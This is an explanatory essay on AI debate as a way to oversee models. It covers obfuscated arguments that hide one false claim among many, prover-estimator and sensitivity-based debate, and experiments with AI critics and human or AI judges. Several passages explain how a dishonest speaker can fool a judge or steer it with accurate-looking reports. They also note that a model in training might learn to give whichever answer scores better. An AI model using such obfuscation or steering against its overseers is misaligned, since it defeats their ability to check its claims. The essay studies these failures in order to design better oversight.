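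The same thing can be done in pure logic, where it is possible to count the flaws. Take a claim P, and another claim Q whose truth neither debater knows. Replace P with two claims:

- If Q, then P.
- If "if Q, then P" is true, then P.

Together these imply P, so a debater who asserts both has a valid argument for it. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If P is true, both claims are therefore true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Q:

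| P | Q | If Q, then P | If "if Q, then P" is true, then P |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | true |
| false | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |

Since neither debater knows whether Q is true, neither knows which claim is false. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, using new unknowns. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ claims, exactly one of which is false. Barnes and Christiano work through two rounds, which give one false claim in four. Ten rounds give one in 1,024, and a judge picking claims at random would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

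### Why the judge cannot just reject these arguments

If a judge rejects any argument that the other side calls obfuscated, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, true argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Ignoring every objection that fails to name a faulty step would instead let the obfuscator always win.

The judge can learn little from the arguments themselves, because honest arguments can also be long and fail at any of many steps. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The debaters disagreed only slightly on the final claims the judge would have to decide; the largest gap was about 100% against 96% confidence. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who does not know physics.

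An honest expert may well recognise an obfuscated argument. But the expert may be relying on intuition built up from many similar problems, and may have no way to convey it to the judge.

Asking both sides to write out their arguments in full, with every step simple enough for the judge, solves the problem because the honest debater can then find the flaw by reading. However, this works only for arguments short enough to write out, and people hoped debate would also work for longer ones. An expert's knowledge can depend on concepts that took years to learn, and an argument that avoids those concepts might be too long for anyone to write.

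*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explored another reply, in which the critic tests whether the speaker can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. In the RSA case, the critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the speaker whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because the critic knows the factors, it can tell if the copy lies. But the test question must look just like a real one, and the post gives a cryptographic example where creating such a question is as hard as solving the original problem. The copy could also answer "I don't know". That ought to count against a speaker who claims to know the answers to similar questions, but in the discussion of the post the researchers said they had no useful way to define "similar".

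### Making the speaker find the mistake

In the debates so far, the critic has to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; method first published in 2025) gives the harder job to the speaker, called the prover. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of picking one to attack. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that sub-claim, and at the end a human judges a single small question. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

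Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The sub-claim the prover picks will probably be true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that sub-claim in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about one point. To gain more, the prover would need to know where the flaw is, but the argument was built so that nobody knows. The estimator can therefore win while admitting that it doesn't know either.

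This protection also blocks some true arguments. Suppose an honest prover's conclusion depends on 20 sub-claims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each sub-claim then gets a 95% chance of being true, which is only five points too low, but together the estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The prover can challenge only one estimate at a time and gains almost nothing by doing so.

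Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise honest provers a win only if their arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument with 20 necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 20. The lower ρ is, the less a small doubt about each sub-claim can cast doubt on the conclusion. An honest prover can look for a more stable argument for the same conclusion, but if there is none, it will lose even though the conclusion is true, because the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones and rejects both. Programmers face a similar demand when they have to defend their code with enough overlapping tests that doubts about any one test hardly matter.

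In July 2026 the team published a correction to the main theorem because the original definition of stability was wrong. That definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given the others, while the corrected one uses each sub-claim's own probability. The change can matter a lot. The dishonest estimator above gets each sub-claim's own probability wrong by only five percentage points, but its story implies that if the other 19 sub-claims are true, the twentieth is certainly false.

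An honest estimator does not need stability to beat a false argument. But the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so individual false claims may still get through. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The paper is purely theoretical, though researchers have tried to train models with this method.

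This rule works especially badly for mathematical proofs, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for less precise sub-claims.

### Rejecting conclusions that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by four of the same researchers, describes a simpler method. The speaker, Alice, lists her sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the sub-claims determine the conclusion. The critic, Bob, wins at once if he shows that the conclusion is too *sensitive*, meaning that errors in only a few sub-claims could overturn it. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

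In their example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says 66 of them, or two thirds, support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her, even if he has no idea which papers are bad.

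If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper among them would overturn her majority. Bob's chance of finding it with one pick is 1 in 50. Alice loses when Bob points out how fragile her majority is, even if all 50 papers are sound, unless the judge has allowed for arguments this sensitive.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases, assuming that whoever checks a paper makes no mistakes.

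| What Alice says | Fewest false sub-claims if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and all must be | 1 of 99 | 1.0% | 296 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim that needs 50 | 1 of 50 | 2.0% | 149 |
| 66 of 99 do | 17 of 66 | 25.8% | 11 |
| 90 of 99 do | 41 of 90 | 45.6% | 5 |

For arguments more complicated than a majority vote, Bob must decide how often to pick each sub-claim. He gives every sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the overall total, ρ, as small as possible, and picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If the conclusion is false, his pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of being a false sub-claim. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight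 of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Computer scientists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability.

If a paper is too difficult for the judge, Alice has to break down the claim that the paper is sound, and Bob picks again. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of following a lie down three levels. Running the debate 64 times catches a false claim about 63% of the time, and running it 191 times catches it 95% of the time. Each run ends with one question for a human, while checking every sub-claim would take 99³, or 970,299, questions if there were 99 sub-claims at each of three levels.

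A strict limit at each level does not by itself keep the number of questions manageable. In the logical construction with 1,024 claims, each step splits a claim into two that must both hold, so its ρ is only 2, which would pass a limit of 4. But the construction has ten levels, so Bob's chance of reaching the false claim in one run is 1/2¹⁰, which is 1 in 1,024 again. A judge therefore has to limit the depth of an argument as well as its sensitivity.

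Li and colleagues get stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate offers. Their guarantees hold for each individual claim, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. But the guarantees depend on the human answering the final questions correctly. Suppose Alice's claim is true, but the human wrongly faults 1% of true statements and Alice loses after any single failure. She would survive 191 runs only about 15% of the time, so the judge would need to re-examine apparent failures here too.

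Under this rule, unlike an opacity penalty, Alice loses because of a property of her argument that Bob can demonstrate, whether or not the judge could follow the argument. The rule also gives an honest speaker something to fix. The manager could ask the engineers which of their findings could be wrong without changing the conclusion. If they say none, the manager can ask for further evidence that does not depend on the same flood statistics. Some true conclusions will have only one delicate argument to support them, and the manager must then either check every step or leave the question unsettled.

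### A limit on what any such method can do

Li and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can do much better. If the best way to break down a claim has d levels, each with the same ρ, any method that reliably reaches the right verdict needs a number of human answers roughly proportional to ρᵈ. With three levels, a ρ of 4 and at most a 5% chance of error either way, the method needs at least 58 answers. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

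Their proof is about a judge who asks fewer questions than that. Many different sets of wrong answers would overturn the conclusion, and the judge cannot check for all of them, so there is at least one set that the judge will probably miss. If the errors are in that set, the judge will usually see the same answers as for a true claim and give the same verdict.

The result treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that the method can ask a person questions and receive answers but cannot use any knowledge of how the person reaches them. It also assumes that the final questions are all different. In other areas of computer science, researchers have built much more powerful methods by looking inside the procedure that gives the answers. Li and colleagues doubt this would work here, because it would require something like reading the code of human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker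 assumption about how people judge could help, and think further progress needs some change of this kind.

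## Bringing in a critic

The proofs about debate assume that both speakers argue as well as they can. Researchers have also run debates with real speakers and counted how often the judge reached the right answer. The manager who got lost on page 94 of the dam report must decide whether to pay a second engineer to comment on it. That engineer cannot teach the manager flood statistics by Friday, but could write, "The table on page 97 leaves out the largest flood on record," and the manager could look at the table.

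In the experiments below, no AI speaker learned from the judge's verdicts. Speakers trained to win raise further problems.

### Early experiments

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates about stories that the judges had not read. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. With GPT-4 in place of the human speakers, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, again when only the speakers could see the text.

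The hidden text seems to have mattered a great deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. They add that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, covering mathematics, coding and logic, found smaller gains over consultancy. An opponent who quotes a missing passage gives the judge new information, but the manager already has all 180 pages and cannot follow them.

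### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything except the answer key. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong AI model wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. After further speeches from both sides, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

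They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, and R is the share of the cases of that kind that the judge found. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution. Its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never identifies a wrong solution.

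The table shows the change from consultancy to debate. The error columns give errors as a share of all solutions judged. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, according to an AI model that reviewed transcripts.

| Speakers / judge | Macro-F1 (points) | False acceptances | False rejections | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
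| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% → 53% |

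Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and made no detectable difference to the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. Consultancy makes a judge more willing to approve both right and wrong solutions. When the Gemini judge saw only the solution to a puzzle, it wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 13.3%. Hearing the first model's explanation cut false rejections to 0.8% but raised false acceptances to 18.3%. Adding a critic lowered false acceptances to 8.3%. But the Opus judge's false acceptance rate in debate, 18.5%, was still higher than its 16.0% rate with no explanation, so its gain over seeing only the solution came from rejecting fewer right answers.

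**The critic has to be better than the judge** at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings and two of them gained nothing. In those two, the critic was about as good at classifying solutions as a judge who saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues tested this condition more directly by giving the first pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate, so the benefit of having a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

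**The judge has to check what the critic says** instead of taking it on trust. One programming task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes all added up to a given total. The program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem, added a trivial one and approved the program. When a critic explained what the smallest possible total was, the judge worked out that minimum for itself, tried an impossible total and saw the program return a tree that did not match that total.

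The critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker. There were only five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so it is unclear which failure mattered. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic. The team's June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the judges' behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping". In the first pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would account for some of the difference. Still,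 an AI judge that writes out its checks may not be relying on them.

The post also added mathematics, bringing the count to five successes in eight pairings. In one of those successes, debate only avoided the harm done by one-sided explanation. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

A commenter objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 by giving both verdicts about equally often, so debate could look better without being more informative. The team replied that ordinary accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles. The commenter also thought the set-up was closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. That description is fair, though the manager would also want a second engineer to be free to agree.

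#### Why rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues reran the debates with only the solution and the critic's first comment. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and its macro-F1 did not measurably change. With the Opus models, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and the short version $0.76.

This is probably because the first comment already gave the judge something to test. Once a judge has run a program on an input that breaks it, another speech adds little. Rebuttals did change the weakest judge's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge's macro-F1 did not improve.

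This may not apply to the dam. One failing input proves a program wrong, but the engineers may have a good reason for leaving a flood out of their table, and the manager should let them explain it.

### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In consultancy, they could also ask the model questions.

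| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |

People who heard only one side changed their minds for the worse about as often as for the better, but they became much more confident. A manager who feels reassured after an hour with the engineers may likewise be more confident without being more likely to be right.

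The benefit of debate is less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance with so few people. Being right 57.6% of the time is also not much better than guessing between two statements. The task was hard mainly because the facts were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was long, so this experiment too mostly tested missing information.

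Readers' confidence was at least somewhat informative after a debate. Among everyone who read one, including people who later joined a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Confidence was not a similar guide to accuracy in Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates, so it is probably more informative when neither speaker is manipulating the judge.

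AI judges gave mixed results on the same questions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew many of the facts and so had less to learn from a debate. They also suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. On this view, Gemma may have been too weak to assess the arguments, and Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters to need them. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was also close to the debaters and still improved. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap themselves.

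### Panels of judges

A company could ask several managers to read the critic's comments. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result for human judges in the study. Accuracy rose by about 19 points with either voting method, compared with 13 points when the same 216 people were counted individually.

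Weighted voting beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72, a difference too small to favor either method. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from people's separate answers, so the members never met or voted together.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition, people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their mean confidence rose from 66 to 71.

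AI panels had a more serious problem with discussion. The researchers instructed some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, whereas a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers also told those judges to adopt different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models made the difference.

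A panel should therefore vote before discussing the argument. Voting removes errors that differ from one judge to the next, but it won't help if three managers all misread flood statistics in the same way.

### Letting the speakers settle it

The manager could instead ask the two engineers to find out together where they disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI models on 620 difficult exam questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They kept only questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step behind the disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

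The judges were right 19.6% of the time on their own, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after seeing two separate explanations with no exchange between the models, and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion. So forcing a model to keep defending a wrong answer in a debate left the judges worse off than showing them separate explanations. In another test with one pair of speakers, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about three points worse for stronger ones.

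In the collaborative method, the speakers agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge was deferring to the speakers, so the result doesn't show that collaboration makes arguments easier for weak judges to assess. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative method, though a judge would need to know which model was better.

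Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on honest speakers. If both engineers settle on a wrong answer, the manager no longer has a disagreement as a warning.

### Accurate reports that still steer the judge

A critic who catches every false statement can still leave a speaker some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a form of debate in which a speaker reports a long series of probabilities. A critic who challenges an estimate wins only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The speaker can therefore push each estimate slightly in one direction without losing.

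In their model, the speaker uses these small shifts to convey something about a second question that the judge wasn't asked to decide. For example, the engineers could be right that the dam is safe and keep every figure within the agreed margin, yet consistently choose figures that make an earlier contractor's work look poor. The manager would reach the correct verdict on the dam but might also form a low opinion of the contractor. A speaker can convey more information this way as the number of rounds increases.

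Holland and colleagues propose that the critic should also compare estimates across several rounds and object if the errors are consistently in the same direction. Their analysis measures how much information the transcript contains about the second question. No judges took part, so it does not show how much such framing would change anyone's mind.

### A test to run before relying on a critic

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has said that the experiments since then have been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. One difficulty is sample size. With 120 puzzles, the estimated gain for the Gemini pairing had a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 23 points, and a failure confined to a few unusual arguments would not show up in such an average. The choice of task is also a difficulty, because a critic of a computer program can show the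 judge an input that breaks it, while a critic of an obfuscated argument has no comparable evidence. Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates, would prefer experiments that use well-trained judges and require very high reliability, not just a significant improvement over a baseline.

Until such experiments exist, a judge can run a small test on its own kind of case. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample with known answers before using debate. A version that also covers the doubts above would go like this:

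1. Collect about 100 past cases whose outcomes are now known, with plenty of wrong claims and some long arguments among them. The judge and the critic each assess every case separately. If the critic does no better than the judge, stop.
2. On a fresh set of cases, give the judge the critic's comments and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
3. In some cases, replace the comment with a confident but false objection. A judge who checks will reject most of these, and a judge who copies will follow them.
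4. Look at the wrong claims that the critic caught, and count how often it named a step that the judge could examine. If it usually said only that there must be a mistake somewhere, it will be little help against an obfuscator.

A sample of this size is enough to identify a useless critic, but not to establish that a critic is reliable. The water company may have only a handful of old dam reports, which is too few even to identify a useless one. The manager can still hire the second engineer, but should act only on objections that the manager or an independent laboratory can check.

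## How each scoring rule changes what speakers do: a worked example

After the checks and the critic's comments, the manager will still have some arguments that nobody at the water company can follow. The scores these arguments get affect how engineers write the next ones. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this effect.

### The choices speakers face

Suppose engineers send the company 100 reports a year, and 60 of them reach a true conclusion. Every engineer knows whether their own conclusion is true. The engineers with true conclusions are honest experts. They could make 42 of their 60 reports (70%) clear enough for the manager to follow. The other 18 depend on ideas the manager could not learn in time. The 40 engineers with false conclusions could also write clearly, but the manager would then usually catch the flaw.

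A clear true report scores 0.95 and a clear false one scores 0.1. These are also the chances that the manager approves them, since the manager sometimes misjudges even clear reports. Writing clearly takes an honest engineer time and effort equivalent to 0.2 points. An opaque report scores s, which the manager announces in advance. Each engineer wants the highest score after subtracting any such effort.

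An honest expert who can write clearly gets 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 for a clear report and s for an opaque one, so writing clearly is the better choice when s is below 0.75. An engineer with a false conclusion gets only 0.1 for a clear report, and so gains by writing an opaque one whenever s is above 0.1.

| Score for opaque reports (s) | Who writes clearly | Opaque and true | Opaque and false | Share of opaque reports that are true |
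|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Honest experts who can, and everyone with a false conclusion | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.75 | Honest experts who can | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Above 0.75 | Nobody | 60 | 40 | 60% |

To score an opaque report, the manager needs the base rate for opaque reports, which can be much lower than the base rate for all reports. Say the manager knows that 60 of 100 reports are true and so gives every opaque report a score of 0.6. At that score, the honest experts who can write clearly do so, which takes 42 true reports out of the opaque pile. Only 18 of the remaining 58 are true, or 31%. In this model, 0.31 is also the only score that equals the share of opaque reports that are true when the manager uses it.

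Under deference, the manager adopts the engineers' stated confidence. They all claim to be certain, so s is 1 and nobody writes clearly, not even the 42 honest experts who could.

A full opacity penalty sets s at 0. This forces the obfuscators to write clearly, and the manager rejects 36 of their 40 reports. But the 18 true reports that nobody can make clear also score 0, so the company loses 18% of all submitted reports. The opaque reports are now all true, but the manager still cannot start approving them, because the obfuscators would go back to writing opaque reports. Zhang and colleagues' rule of rejecting a claim when time for checks runs out creates a similar incentive.

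The effect of abstaining depends on what an unscored report earns. If it earns nothing, engineers behave as they would under the penalty. If it earns 0.6, the average for all reports, they behave as they would under the base rate. The manager should not give unscored reports the average of the scored ones. The scored reports are all clear and true, so their average is 0.95, and an engineer who could get 0.95 for an opaque report would not bother to write a clear one.

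### What the manager gains from each rule

Suppose the company gains 1 from approving a true report and loses 3 from approving a false one. If a report has probability p of being true, the average gain from approving it is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. (Honest experts also stop writing clearly at a score of 0.75, but the match is a coincidence.) In this model, at most 60% of opaque reports are true unless the manager scores them below 0.1, so the manager should not approve them without further evidence, such as a paid outside review.

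| Rule | Gain from true reports | Loss from false reports | Return per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer and approve everything | 60 | 120 | −0.60 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score opaque reports at 0.31 and approve 31% of them at random | 45.5 | 37.2 | 0.08 |
| Score opaque reports at 0 and refuse them | 39.9 | 12 | 0.28 |
| Score opaque reports at 0.31 but never act on them | 39.9 | 0 | 0.40 |

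Deferring is worse than refusing everything. The best rule in the table separates scoring a report from acting on it. The engineers receive 0.31 for an opaque report, but the manager does not use that number to decide whether to raise the water level.

This rule and the penalty approve the same true reports, and both miss the 18 that nobody can make clear. But under the penalty, 40 engineers send clear false reports, and the manager wrongly approves four of them, which lowers the total by 12. A score of 0.31 gives those engineers a reason to send opaque reports instead, which do no harm. If the manager never wrongly approved a clear false report, the two rules would produce the same total.

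Any score between 0.1 and 0.75 would keep the obfuscators in the pile. A score of 0.15 does this while awarding about half as much as 0.31, but it is no longer the manager's honest estimate of the probability that an opaque report is true.

The advantage disappears if engineers care about approval instead of the score. An engineer whose client wants the higher water level gains nothing from a score of 0.31 that never leads to approval, and will treat the rule as a penalty. Separating the score from approval is more realistic for an AI model in training, because training can use the score whether or not anyone acts on the answer.

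### Why rewarding opacity may bring more of it

The model fixes the number of true and false reports in advance, but a real engineer can often choose between finding the right answer and making one up. With s at 0.31, an engineer earns 0.31 for inventing an opaque report, which takes almost no work, and 0.75 for a clear true report, which takes research. Research is therefore worth doing only if the effort it takes is worth less than 0.44. Under the penalty, the alternative to research earns only 0.1, so the limit rises to 0.65.

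When a report cannot be made clear, no value of s rewards the research, because the report gets the same score whether it is true or false.

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies how being able to hide bad results affects which project a person chooses. One project is certain to be worth 4, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. An observer cannot see which project the person chose. The person sometimes gets evidence of the result and can show it or keep quiet. If the observer expects the safe project and takes silence to mean 4, the person does better by gambling, since they can show a 6 and hide a 0. But the observer can work this out, so if evidence arrives no more than half the time, the person ends up choosing the gamble and the observer values it at 3 on average. An engineer who can hide a failed analysis in an opaque report may likewise prefer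 a risky method to a dependable one.

Assuming that writing clearly lowers every expert's payoff by the same 0.2 may also make the base rate look better than it is. Suppose it lowers the payoff by 0.7 for 13 of the 42 honest experts. They would get 0.25 for a clear report, which is more than an opaque one gets under the penalty but less than the 0.31 it gets under the base rate. If they stopped writing clearly, the manager's return from the base rate would fall from 0.40 to just under 0.28, about the same as under the penalty. If opaque reports scored 0.15, these experts would still write clearly and the obfuscators would still write opaque reports, so the return would remain 0.40. A low score can be safer than either zero or the base rate, as long as it is higher than what a false claim could get in a clear report.

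The penalty can also tempt honest experts to switch to a false conclusion. An expert whose true report cannot be made clear gets 0 for it, but would get 0.1 for a clear false report. Professional conscience would stop most engineers from doing this, but an AI model in training might learn to give whichever answer scores better.

### The unravelling argument

The case for a full penalty is strongest when every honest speaker can make a true argument clear, because anyone who fails to do so must then have something to hide. Economists call a version of this the unravelling argument.

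Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives an example with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may not lie, but may say nothing or say only "at least six." Buyers should conclude that such a box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the exact number.

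*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman reveals everything that matters. This result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing.

The manager's situation violates the first condition and probably the second. Grossman limits the argument to information that is easy to communicate, which excludes his example of a doctor whose work on ulcers would take years of medical training to explain. It also excludes the 18 true reports that cannot be made clear. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A manager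 with time for only three of the report's findings should expect the engineers to choose the three most favourable to them.

A similar problem arises when some sellers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and pass for sellers who know nothing. The obfuscators in the opaque pile hide among the 18 honest reports in the same way. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes the result as partial disclosure, in which some companies reveal what they know and others do not.

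How much suspicion an opaque report deserves depends on how many true arguments honest experts can make clear:

| True arguments that can be made clear | Share of opaque reports that are true | Return from the base rate without acting | Return from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 70% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The share of opaque reports that are true and the return without acting both assume an opaque score between 0.1 and 0.75. In the last row, the manager would have to set that score above the base rate of 0%, because a score of 0 would lead the obfuscators to write clear reports instead. At 100%, the unravelling argument holds, and the manager can treat opacity as proof that a report is false. At 10%, an opaque report is almost as likely to be true as any other, so the manager learns very little from opacity.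 Clear reports are then mostly false, and the manager's few mistakes about them cost more than the six true reports that can be made clear earn. The penalty therefore loses money, and the manager would do better to refuse everything.

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2020), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, also find that opacity can be a poor guide to quality. In their model, a designer chooses both a product's quality and its complexity, and complex products are not necessarily low in quality.

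The right percentage for an AI speaker is hard to estimate. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of the written reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still produce reasoning that weaker models can use. The models wrote this reasoning to solve problems, and might help weaker models more if asked for an explanation. Training may not encourage helpful reasoning on its own, because the open-source reward models the study tested, which score outputs during training, did not favour reasoning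 that helped weaker models.

### When the judge trusts the speaker too much

*Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004) models understanding as depending on both a sender and a receiver. The probability that the receiver understands is x × y, where x is the sender's effort to explain and y is the receiver's effort to follow. If either makes no effort, the receiver learns nothing from the argument. In the paper's example of a thirty-page mathematical proof, a reader who has only one minute, or who doesn't know the mathematics, can only judge whether the author is competent and has a reason to be careful.

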